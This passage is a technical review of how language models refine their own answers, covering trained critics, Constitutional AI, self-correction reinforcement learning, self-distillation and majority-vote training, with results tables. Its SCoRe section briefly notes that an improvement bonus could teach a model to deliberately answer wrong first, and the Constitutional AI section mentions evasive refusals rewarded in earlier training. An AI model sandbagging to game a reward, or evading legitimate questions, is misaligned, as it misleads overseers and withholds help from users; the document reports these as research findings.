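One task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household, was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt, the model found both objects on one desk, took the mug, and then tried to use a lamp at a different desk. It then wrote a note of where the lamp was and that it should go there first. On the second attempt, it went straight to the right desk and turned on the lamp. Agents using Reflexion completed 130 of 134 such tasks within 12 attempts, while agents that started over without notes stopped improving after six or seven. Failure was detected by a rule of thumb, which was whether the agent had taken more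 than 30 actions or had repeated an action with the same result more than three times.

For programming, the model wrote its own tests, at most six per problem. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. The tests explain much of the difference. Among programs that passed the model's own tests, about 1% were wrong on HumanEval and 16% on MBPP, and the loop accepted these wrong programs without revising them further.

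Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the method on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt by GPT-4 | 60% |
| Written reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without written reflection | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

Without tests, the model could not identify which programs were already correct, and it broke some of them. When it had tests but did not reflect, the tests showed that a program had failed, but the model did not fix it. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the table is weak evidence, though it fits the mathematics results in Self-Refine. A failure signal was not always enough. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent's notes were unhelpful and its results were not improving.

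### Where the feedback comes from

The most convenient critic is the model that wrote the answer, since no other system is needed, but it may miss an error for the same reason it made the error. A stronger model can help. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, could not follow the prompts for feedback and revision. When ChatGPT did both steps instead, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. But ChatGPT solved 74.8% of these problems by itself, so a user with access to it would have got better results by asking it directly.

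Tools and tests provide information that the model does not have. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, compared several sources of feedback on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder wrote every first draft and every revision. All figures are percentages of the whole set of problems:

| Feedback | Solved | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs broken |
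|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Critique by the same model | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Raw test results | 9.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Critique by the same model after reading the test results | 11.8% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Critique by a trained critic, without test results | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

Without help, the model broke almost as many programs as it fixed. Giving it raw test results helped only a little, because an error message shows that a program fails but not how to fix it. The model improved more when it first turned the test results into a critique. The trained critic did equally well, even though it wrote its critiques without seeing any test results.

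The last two columns of the table determine whether more rounds will help. Let $q$ be the share of answers that are right before a round, $r$ the chance that a right answer stays right, and $f$ the chance that a wrong answer gets fixed. After the round, the share of right answers is

$$q' = rq + f(1-q)$$

If $r$ and $f$ stay the same, repeated rounds bring the share towards $f/(1-r+f)$, wherever it started. Xie and colleagues simulated a weak critic, with $r = 0.7$ and $f = 0.15$, and a strong one, with $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$. By this formula, the share approaches 33% with the weak critic and 75% with the strong one. A model that starts at 10% gains from either critic, but one that starts at 50% gains only from the strong critic, and the weak one lowers its accuracy to 42.5% in the first round. The same critic can therefore help on hard problems and do harm on easy ones, unless the program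 can identify correct answers and leave them unchanged.

### Training a critic on the revisions it leads to

Training a critic requires some measure of a good critique, but critiques have no answer key. Researchers instead reward the critic when the revised answer is better. *RL4F* (2023), an early method of this kind, uses the final result on the task as the reward and trains only the critic, leaving the model that writes the answers unchanged. Xie and colleagues reward a critique if the revised program passes all its tests. *Critique-RL* (2025) adds a separate goal, that the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones, and uses two stages to train for both this and helpful advice.

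Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, apply the idea to tasks without tests as well, including dialogue and summaries. For each draft $y_0$, the critic writes four critiques. The model that wrote the draft then produces five revisions from each critique, and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares every revision with the draft. A revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the draft. The reward for a critique $c$, which the researchers call its utility, is the average over its $M$ revisions:

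$$\text{CU}(c) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{PS}(y_j, y_0)$$

where $\text{PS}$ is the score of a single revision. If the judge prefers three of five revisions, calls one a tie and rejects one, the critique earns $3.5/5 = 0.7$. The judge makes each comparison twice with the order reversed, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. Training then raises the probability of critiques with high utility, with the same kind of penalty for moving away from the starting model as in RLHF.

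The researchers trained five critics with 7 to 13 billion parameters and tested them on answers from Llama models with 7 to 70 billion. GPT-4 rated the first drafts 5.25 out of 10 on average. Revisions that the models made without a separate critic scored 5.97. With Llama-3-8B as critic, revisions scored 6.33 before it was trained for the role and 6.62 afterwards. This was slightly above the 6.44 for revisions with Llama-3-70B as critic without that training.

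On questions with a known answer, the small critic helped less than the large one. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 42.1% for the first drafts to 71.0% with the trained 8-billion-parameter critic and 76.1% with the untrained 70-billion-parameter one. Part of such a gain may come from the critic solving the problem itself and including the solution in its critique.

The most informative comparison is with a critic trained on the judge's opinion of the critiques themselves, which is the more obvious method. For Llama-3-8B, this training lowered the quality of revisions from 6.33 to 6.07. The resulting critiques were thorough, but their suggestions were often vague. Three doctoral students evaluated 200 answers and preferred the revisions from the critic trained on utility in 47.5% of cases and those from the other critic in 27%.

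Yu and colleagues also ran three rounds of critique and revision with two of their critics. The answers kept improving through all three rounds, while the comparison critics brought little improvement after the second. In Xie and colleagues' programming experiments, a trained critic raised the share of problems solved from 7.9% to 11.8% after one round, 14.2% after two and 15.2% after three. The gains shrank each round, but the number of correct programs that the revisions broke hardly changed.

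A correct critique can also be useless to the model that has to follow it. Kim and colleagues gave the same drafts to small and large critics. A judge rated the large models' critiques more highly, but the revisions based on them were hardly better on average. When they gave the same critiques to small and large writers, the large ones followed them more closely and improved more. Their training method therefore rewards a critique only if it addresses a real weakness, the writer follows it, and the draft improves in that respect. On creative writing and research reports, an 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way outperformed a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training, although the judge that supplied the rewards was again a language model.

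Training a critic loses some of the original appeal of self-refinement, because the critic needs training data and part of the standard it applies is now in its weights. But the model that writes the answers can stay unchanged, and it need not be the one the critic was trained with. Xie and colleagues trained their critic on revisions by Qwen2.5-Coder, then paired it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights they could not access. Over repeated rounds, the critic increased the number of CodeContests problems GPT-4o solved by up to 23.5%.

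## The case for training the improvement into the model

With four rounds of self-refinement, the model writes a draft, four critiques and four revisions for every question, and the user reads only the last revision. Supporters of further training would also fine-tune the model on these final answers, or on answers that won a vote, as examples of what it should have written in the first place. The aim is internalisation, where the model produces in a single pass what previously took a vote or a loop. Whether this saves computation overall depends on how many questions the model answers afterwards.

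Training can also use feedback that won't be available once the model is in use. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that users want a good answer on the first try, not a conversation about improving a bad one. Training can be repeated, too, because a better model produces better drafts and votes, which supply better examples for the next round. A loop around a fixed model starts from the same ability every time.

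### Fine-tuning on revised answers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this approach to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful answers. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.

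The program then asks the model for a critique, using fixed wording, of how the response is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law. Next, the program asks, again in fixed wording, for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the new version advises the user against the idea.

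Each pair of requests expresses a principle, and the principles together form the "constitution". The researchers wrote 16 principles, and the program picked one at random for each of four rounds of revision. The model revised its answers to 182,831 prompts. People wrote about a quarter of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest.

Bai and colleagues paired each original prompt with its revised answer, leaving out the first draft, the principle and the critique. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The model therefore learned to give the revised kind of answer immediately.

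The researchers measured the effect of repeated revision using reward models trained on human judgments. Harmlessness scores rose with every round, while helpfulness scores fell. When the researchers read samples themselves, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later revisions was less obvious. They also warned that the reward models were less reliable at high scores.

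Bai and colleagues then skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly. Small models produced more harmless revisions when they wrote a critique first, but large models did about equally well without one. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were still generally more harmless than its drafts. This differs from the sentiment task in Self-Refine, where rewriting without feedback achieved nothing, possibly because a request to remove harmful content already specifies what to change. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

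Fine-tuning on revisions was not enough by itself. Paid workers who compared the models judged the fine-tuned model more harmless than the helpful-only model, but less harmless than a model trained by RLHF to be both helpful and harmless, and less helpful than either. Bai and colleagues used it as the starting point for a second stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

In this stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. The researchers then ask another language model a multiple-choice question about the answers, such as which is less harmful, and use the probabilities it assigns to the two options as the label. If it assigns 70% to A and 30% to B, the reward model learns to reproduce that split rather than to treat A as the clear winner. The researchers combine these labels with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model on both, and continue as in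 ordinary RLHF.

When the judging model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were too extreme, usually close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

Workers rated the final assistant as more harmless than the RLHF models, without a large loss of helpfulness, and it almost never evaded a question. But the comparison probably favoured it, because the researchers told the workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The human labels behind the RLHF model came from an earlier period, when workers had often rewarded evasion. Too much training made the assistant harsh, or led it to tell people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most harmful prompts.

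Ping Yu, Jing Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, trained a model to internalise reasoning methods. The title uses psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1). They ran the model with a slow method, such as rephrasing the question before answering it, and kept the final answers that were consistent across samples. They then fine-tuned the model to give those answers without the intermediate text.

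Training the improvement into the model worked for rephrasing, for ignoring misleading material in a prompt, and for a method of judging answers in several steps. It did not work for chains of thought on grade-school mathematics, where the trained model did little better than it had before training when answering without reasoning. This is probably because the model needs the intermediate results in a written calculation, and these differ for every problem, whereas rephrasing works in much the same way from one question to the next.

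A model can also learn when to reason at length. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that a student model trained on a stronger teacher's short answers wrote responses 27 times shorter than one trained on the teacher's long reasoning, with a 4.6% drop in accuracy. Using long reasoning for difficult questions and short answers for easy ones raised accuracy by 1.3% over long reasoning alone, to 38.9%.

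### Training the model to correct itself

Another option is to keep the second attempt and train the model to make better use of it, as Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Before this training, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and then told it that its solution might contain an error, whether or not it did. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

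The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of good corrections. Kumar and colleagues collected these in two ways. They kept the cases in which the model had successfully corrected itself, and they also built artificial corrections by pairing a wrong solution with a right one to the same problem. For each method, they tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. All figures are percentages of the whole set of problems:

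| Training examples | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Artificial corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Artificial corrections and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

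Every successful correction starts from a wrong answer, so a model trained only on successful corrections has no examples of leaving an answer alone. It changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged prevented most of these mistakes, but the model then fixed fewer errors, and in the last row it fixed none. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". The model can fit the training examples fairly well by writing the best first answer it can and then more or less repeating it.

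The other problem is that the examples contain the old model's mistakes, and fine-tuning changes the mistakes the model makes in its first attempts. As training continued, the model got better at correcting a stored set of old attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, so the model always practises on its current mistakes. The rewards come from an answer key that is available only during training. In the first stage, the model learns to get its second attempt right while a KL penalty keeps its first attempt close to the original model's. It therefore can't succeed by improving its first answer and repeating it.

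The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement between them. Suppose each right answer earns one point. Without the bonus, two right answers earn two points and a successful correction earns one, so the safest strategy is still to repeat a good first answer. With a bonus of twice the change in score between attempts, a successful correction earns three points, two right answers still earn two, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns minus one.

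Such a bonus could also teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem here, since accuracy on the first attempt rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. Accuracy on the second attempt was 64.4%. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied to get 192 and gave the wrong remainder, 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, to get 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, and gave the correct remainder, 3.

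The paper reports a 15.6-point gain in self-correction, which is the difference between the original model losing 11.2 points on its second attempt and SCoRe gaining 4.4. SCoRe's final answers scored 11.8 points higher than the original model's first answers. Of those points, 7.4 came from a better first attempt, so most of the benefit was available in one pass.

SCoRe needs problems with known answers. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*, developed a method for general requests, called EVOLVE, which alternates refinement with preference training. They began with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 before any instruction training, and fine-tuned it by minimising

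$$-\big[\log \pi(y_w\mid x) + \log \pi(y_w\mid x, y_l, z)\big]$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt $x$, and $z$ is an instruction to improve the answer given. The first term teaches the model to write the better answer from the prompt alone. The second teaches it to write the same answer after seeing the worse one. The next step combines DPO with a similar preference loss for refinement.

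The trained model then produces its own data. It answers 5,000 new prompts and refines each answer three times, and a reward model scores the four versions. The researchers turn these scores into new preference pairs, train the model again, and repeat the process with another 10,000 prompts. They tested the model on MATH and on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to general requests with those of a reference model. The AlpacaEval figures are the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for length:

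| Stage of training | AlpacaEval 2, first answer | AlpacaEval 2, after three refinements | MATH, first answer | MATH, after three refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.9 | 20.0 | 32.8 | 45.5 |
| First preference training | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 42.4 |
| One round on its own answers | 32.7 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 47.8 |
| Two rounds | 45.0 | 62.3 | 48.7 | 50.1 |
| Comparison: two rounds of ordinary DPO | 34.1 | 34.5 | 36.7 | 36.3 |

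A model trained with ordinary DPO gained almost nothing from refining its answers. With EVOLVE, the benefit of refinement on AlpacaEval grew from about 4 points to 17, and the first answers also improved. On MATH the benefit shrank from 12.7 points to 1.4, because the first answers improved much more than the refined ones. The MATH result would be expected if the model had internalised the improvement, but Zeng and colleagues describe it as a plateau and blame the lack of training on mathematics.

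The model could improve by training on its own revisions alone, but scores from a separate reward model made the improvement much larger. In an experiment without those scores, the researchers treated the fourth version of each answer as better than the first. After two rounds, the model won 28.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval with its first answers and 41.3% with refined ones, compared with 45.0% and 62.3% when the reward model provided the scores.

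Zeng and colleagues also had the model evaluate each draft in writing before revising it. This worked less well than asking directly for an improved version, which they attribute to the model's weak self-evaluation. The larger models in Constitutional AI could also improve their drafts without writing a critique first.

### Learning from feedback that will later be absent

Models trained with SCoRe and EVOLVE still give their best answers after extra passes. Self-distillation is meant to make those passes unnecessary. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees additional context such as feedback. Another copy, the student, sees only the question and learns to match the teacher. This doesn't require a stronger model, because the teacher's advantage comes from the added context.

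*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) combines this idea with training in self-correction. The model first learns to revise its own attempts after a cue to rephrase a right answer or to start again after a wrong one. It then often revises its work without a cue, which makes its responses extremely long. A second phase distils the revisions into the model's direct answers.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback from the environment, such as an error message from a program. The model answers a question as usual. The computer then puts the feedback into the prompt and goes through the original answer again, calculating how probable the model now finds each possible token at every position. The model does not write a new answer. Training minimises

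$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\mathrm{stopgrad}\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $f$ the feedback, and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before token $t$. The student's next-token probabilities are on the left and the teacher's on the right, and the loss is zero if they match at every token. "Stopgrad" means the training step treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

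Suppose the model has written a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback says not to include $n$. The error is in one small part of the code, where the range is set. The teacher gives the tokens there a lower probability and leaves most of the others nearly unchanged. For each possible token $v$, the training signal is

$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

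If the student gives a token a probability of 80% and the teacher gives it 20%, the signal is $\log(0.2/0.8)$, or about −1.4. If the student gives it 10% and the teacher gives it 60%, the signal is about +1.8.

The usual alternative is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. If a program fails because of one line, GRPO gives every token the same negative signal, including those in the correct lines. If every attempt in the group fails, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing, whereas with self-distillation it can still learn from the error messages.

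Hübotter and colleagues compared the methods on 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Qwen3-8B, an open model, solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. Self-distillation also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. But the training feedback came from half of the tests used for the final score, so the comparison with GRPO is more informative than the paper's comparison with larger models on a public leaderboard.

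The method also works without written feedback if a successful attempt from the same group serves as the extra context for the failed ones. Across tests of science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and its answers were less than a third as long on average. GRPO did better on some of these tests, including biology with Qwen3-8B, where it scored 59.9% against 56.8%.

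The trained student can become better than the original teacher. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 42.5% of the programming problems when its prompt contained the test output and, where available, one of its own successful solutions. After training, it solved 48.3% without this help. The teacher and student are versions of the same model, so the teacher improves during training too, but this has to happen slowly. When the researchers used the latest weights for the teacher at every step, training became unstable and accuracy never exceeded 36.1%.

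Fine-tuning on the original teacher's successful answers, which is closer to the first stage of Constitutional AI, reached only 42.7%. It also harmed other abilities more, lowering the average score on tests unrelated to programming from 43.5 to 41.4, compared with 41.8 after GRPO and 42.4 after self-distillation.

Self-distillation needs a model that can make sense of feedback. It beat GRPO by a wide margin on the larger Qwen3 models and slightly on the smaller ones, but did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The largest gains came from models with about 8 billion parameters, so these experiments don't show how much models above that size would gain.

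In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the feedback was a written critique and the student learned from a new answer. The model answers a question, receives a critique, and writes a second answer. Training then raises or lowers the probability of giving the second answer immediately, with only the original question in the prompt. The size and direction of the change depend on

$$A_i = R(x,y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(x,y_0^j)$$

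where $R$ is the reward, $y_1^i$ is the second answer in attempt $i$, and the $y_0^j$ are the first answers in a group of $N$ attempts. Suppose two of eight first answers are right, and after critiques all eight second answers are right. The average reward of the first answers is 0.25, so each second answer has a positive signal of 0.75. If the researchers had subtracted the average of the second answers instead, as is common, every signal would have been zero. The model would have learned nothing from a critique that worked every time.

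They also tested feedback modelling, in which the model learns both to answer the question and to predict the critique. Predicting the critique gives the model information about what went wrong even when the second attempt fails. The model can later critique its own answers and use those critiques to revise them.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows its results with a single answer and no critique. Accuracy is in percent for the first three tasks, and a language model scored the stories out of 10:

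| Task | Before training | GRPO on one answer | GRPO on both answers | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on the DAPO problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

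On most tasks, training the model to use critiques did little to improve its first answer, so the training had to target that answer explicitly. The one clear exception was a puzzle called Binary Matrix, where GRPO on both answers scored 95.0% and GRPO on a single answer scored 12.5%.

The gains were large on puzzles and much smaller on competition mathematics, where the training and test problems were less alike. Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was right.

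But these critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a model almost 30 times larger than the learner. The experiment supports training on good feedback more than self-improvement, because the critiques could contain knowledge the learner lacked. Hübotter and colleagues' results are better evidence for learning without a stronger model, though their feedback also depended on outside tests.

### Training on the vote

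A majority vote can provide a training signal when there are no tests or critiques. Suppose eight sampled chains for one question give the answer 18 five times, 12 twice and 24 once. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on chains that end in 18. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also uses the losing answers.

Their method picks one of the five chains ending in 18 as the preferred answer and the chain ending in 24 as the rejected one. The two chains ending in 12 are not used. If $V(y)$ is the number of votes for the final answer of chain $y$, and $k$ is the number of chains, the pair has a weight of

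$$w = \frac{V(y^+)-V(y^-)}{k} = \frac{5-1}{8} = 0.5$$

Training uses the DPO loss plus a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred chain, both multiplied by the weight $w$. Clearer majorities have larger weights, so the model learns more from them. A split of seven votes to one, for example, would have a weight of 0.75. In the first round on mathematics, the method discards questions on which the leading answer has less than half the votes. This filter also allows the model to train on new problems it writes itself, because a badly formed problem is unlikely to produce a clear majority.

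The researchers trained Llama-3-8B for two rounds and tested it on GSM8K:

| Training | One greedy chain | Vote of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 51.8% |
| Preference pairs chosen by a reward model | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuning on answers that won the vote | 56.7% | 62.6% |
| Preference pairs chosen by vote | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| Preference pairs chosen with an answer key | 64.3% | 72.6% |

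After training on the vote, the model was 12 points more accurate with a single chain than the original model was with a vote of eight, and within half a point of a model trained with the correct answers. On MATH, which was much harder for this model, single-chain accuracy rose from 14.5% to 19.7%, compared with 20.3% after training with the correct answers.

Voting still added 7 points after training on GSM8K. But accuracy under voting was slightly lower after the second round than after the first, even though single chains had improved. The training makes the model's answers more alike, so voting has less variety to use. Prasad and colleagues found little benefit from a third round on the same kind of data.

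A stricter filter is not always better. On MATH, the researchers required the leading answer to have 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the votes. Raising the threshold made the preferred answers more reliable but cut the number of training pairs from 6,700 to 700. Accuracy after one round was highest with the 50% threshold, at 17.4%, and fell to 14.8% at 70%, almost the same as before training.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions it has to answer, without their solutions. A sampled chain gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the answer with the most votes, and 0 otherwise. In the example with eight samples, the five chains ending in 18 get 1 and the other three get 0. The average reward is 0.625, so before any rescaling GRPO gives each of the five a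 signal of +0.375 and each of the others −0.625. Training therefore makes 18 more likely and both 12 and 24 less likely.

If 18 is correct, an answer key would have given the same rewards. If 12 is correct, seven of the eight rewards are wrong, and the training makes the correct answer rarer. If the correct answer is 30, which none of the chains reached, the rewards of 0 for the chains ending in 12 and 24 are still correct. A mistaken majority therefore does less harm when the wrong answers are scattered, because more of the rewards happen to be correct.

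In the experiments, the model wrote 64 answers for each vote, and 32 of them were used for training. The updated model then wrote answers for a new vote, and training went through the questions many times (80 for AIME 2024). On AIME 2024, the single-answer accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

The results varied considerably between models and subjects:

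| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The gains were small or absent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The method also helped models that had already had extensive reasoning training. For instance, DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

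Zuo and colleagues found that the trained model could exceed the original model's accuracy under voting, even though voting provided all the rewards. As single answers improve, later votes become more accurate, and so do the rewards. In a run with a 1.5-billion-weight model, accuracy with one answer and accuracy under voting both rose throughout training. The final results came close to those of training on the same questions with their correct answers.

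Because the model practised on the test questions, these scores, unlike ordinary test scores, measure how well it can adapt to a known set of questions. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test at a time and measured it on the others. It improved on those too, so it had not merely adapted to particular questions.

The same process can reinforce an error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cases where a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains a larger share of the vote with each round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites further reports of failure and collapse.

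## Is the most common answer the right one?

Majority voting works only if the model's most common answer is usually right, whether the vote chooses the final answer or supplies a reward for training. With enough samples, the vote almost always returns that answer, even when it is wrong.

How often the most common answer is wrong depends on the model and the questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 98% or 99% right in a single attempt, so their most common answer must rarely have been wrong. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 150 recent competition mathematics problems. The most common answer among 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time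 on average. In 57% of the cases where it was wrong, all 16 samples were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

### Questions on which voting lowers accuracy

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of voting on each question separately. If $A_N$ is the expected accuracy of a vote of $N$ samples on one question, then

$$\text{gain} = A_{64} - A_1$$

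and voting "backfires" when the gain is below zero. Suppose a model chooses the right option in 25% of samples and one particular wrong option in 60%. A single sample is right a quarter of the time, but a vote of 64 is almost never right, so the gain is about −25 points.

The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from 2024 without reasoning training. The test was GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of the GPQA science test with 198 questions and four options per question.

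| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average, because the gains were larger than the losses. Qwen would score 46.2% if one could choose the better of a single sample and a vote for each question. The questions where voting hurt therefore lowered Qwen's overall accuracy by 9.3 points, while the others raised it by 12.0. Accuracy fell by an average of about 16 points on each question where voting hurt and rose by about 28 on each of the others.

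The high backfire rates mostly reflect the difficulty of the test. A vote among 64 answers nearly always returns the model's most common answer, so that answer was wrong on about 63% of questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama. Almost every such question counts as a backfire, even if voting only lowers accuracy on it from 3% to zero. The main exceptions are questions that the model never gets right, where voting can't lower accuracy. Voting will therefore backfire on most questions for a model that gets most of them wrong, and on fewer for a more accurate model. Llama was hardly better than random guessing, which would score 25%.

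The finding is solid for these two models. Based on an initial 47 questions, Bahuguna registered a prediction that the backfire rate would be at least 33%, then tested it on the other 151. The rates on those questions were 60.3% and 65.6%.

### Why confidence did not identify these questions

A user could avoid the losses by voting only on questions where it helps, if those questions could be identified with little compute. Bahuguna first tried to identify them by how much the samples agreed. The program drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed. Otherwise, it took a vote of 64. This used 37% fewer samples for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama, but accuracy was almost exactly the same as with a vote of 64 every time.

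Part of the reason is that the rule returns the most common answer among either eight samples or 64. When the model strongly favours a wrong answer, both are usually that answer. The rule could reduce the number of samples needed, but it was unlikely to prevent a backfire.

Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right on only 52.5% of questions. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than the 30.4% on questions where fewer than half of the samples agreed. Bahuguna has no explanation for this.

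The other signal was token entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. The program averaged the entropy over every token in four samples and skipped the large vote if the average was low. For Qwen, this again made no difference to accuracy. Only one of the roughly 600 tokens in a typical chain was the answer, so the average entropy mostly measured how predictable the model's prose was.

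Bahuguna therefore looked at the answer token alone. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the model typically assigned its chosen option a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than that of the next one, probably because the reasoning had already determined the answer by the time the model wrote it. Across the whole test, 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones had very high confidence. But a vote compares samples for the same question, and among those Bahuguna found no reliable difference between right and wrong answers.

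### Reasoning models repeat their mistakes more often

Neither of these models was a reasoning model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the open Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought. Switching the chain of thought on and off shows the effect of reasoning without changing the weights. Each model answered every question eight times.

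Voting can outvote scattered errors more easily than repeated ones. To measure repetition, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ is the number that gave the wrong answer $a$. If six samples are wrong, and four of them give the answer 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20, then $C = 12/30$, or 40%. The table gives the average $C$ for Qwen3-32B and the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right.

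| Test | Wrong answers match, reasoning off → on | Fewer than half of samples right, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 29.7% → 48.7% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 9.6% → 19.3% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | 16.3% → 59.4% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.9% → 74.4% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.0% → 77.1% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

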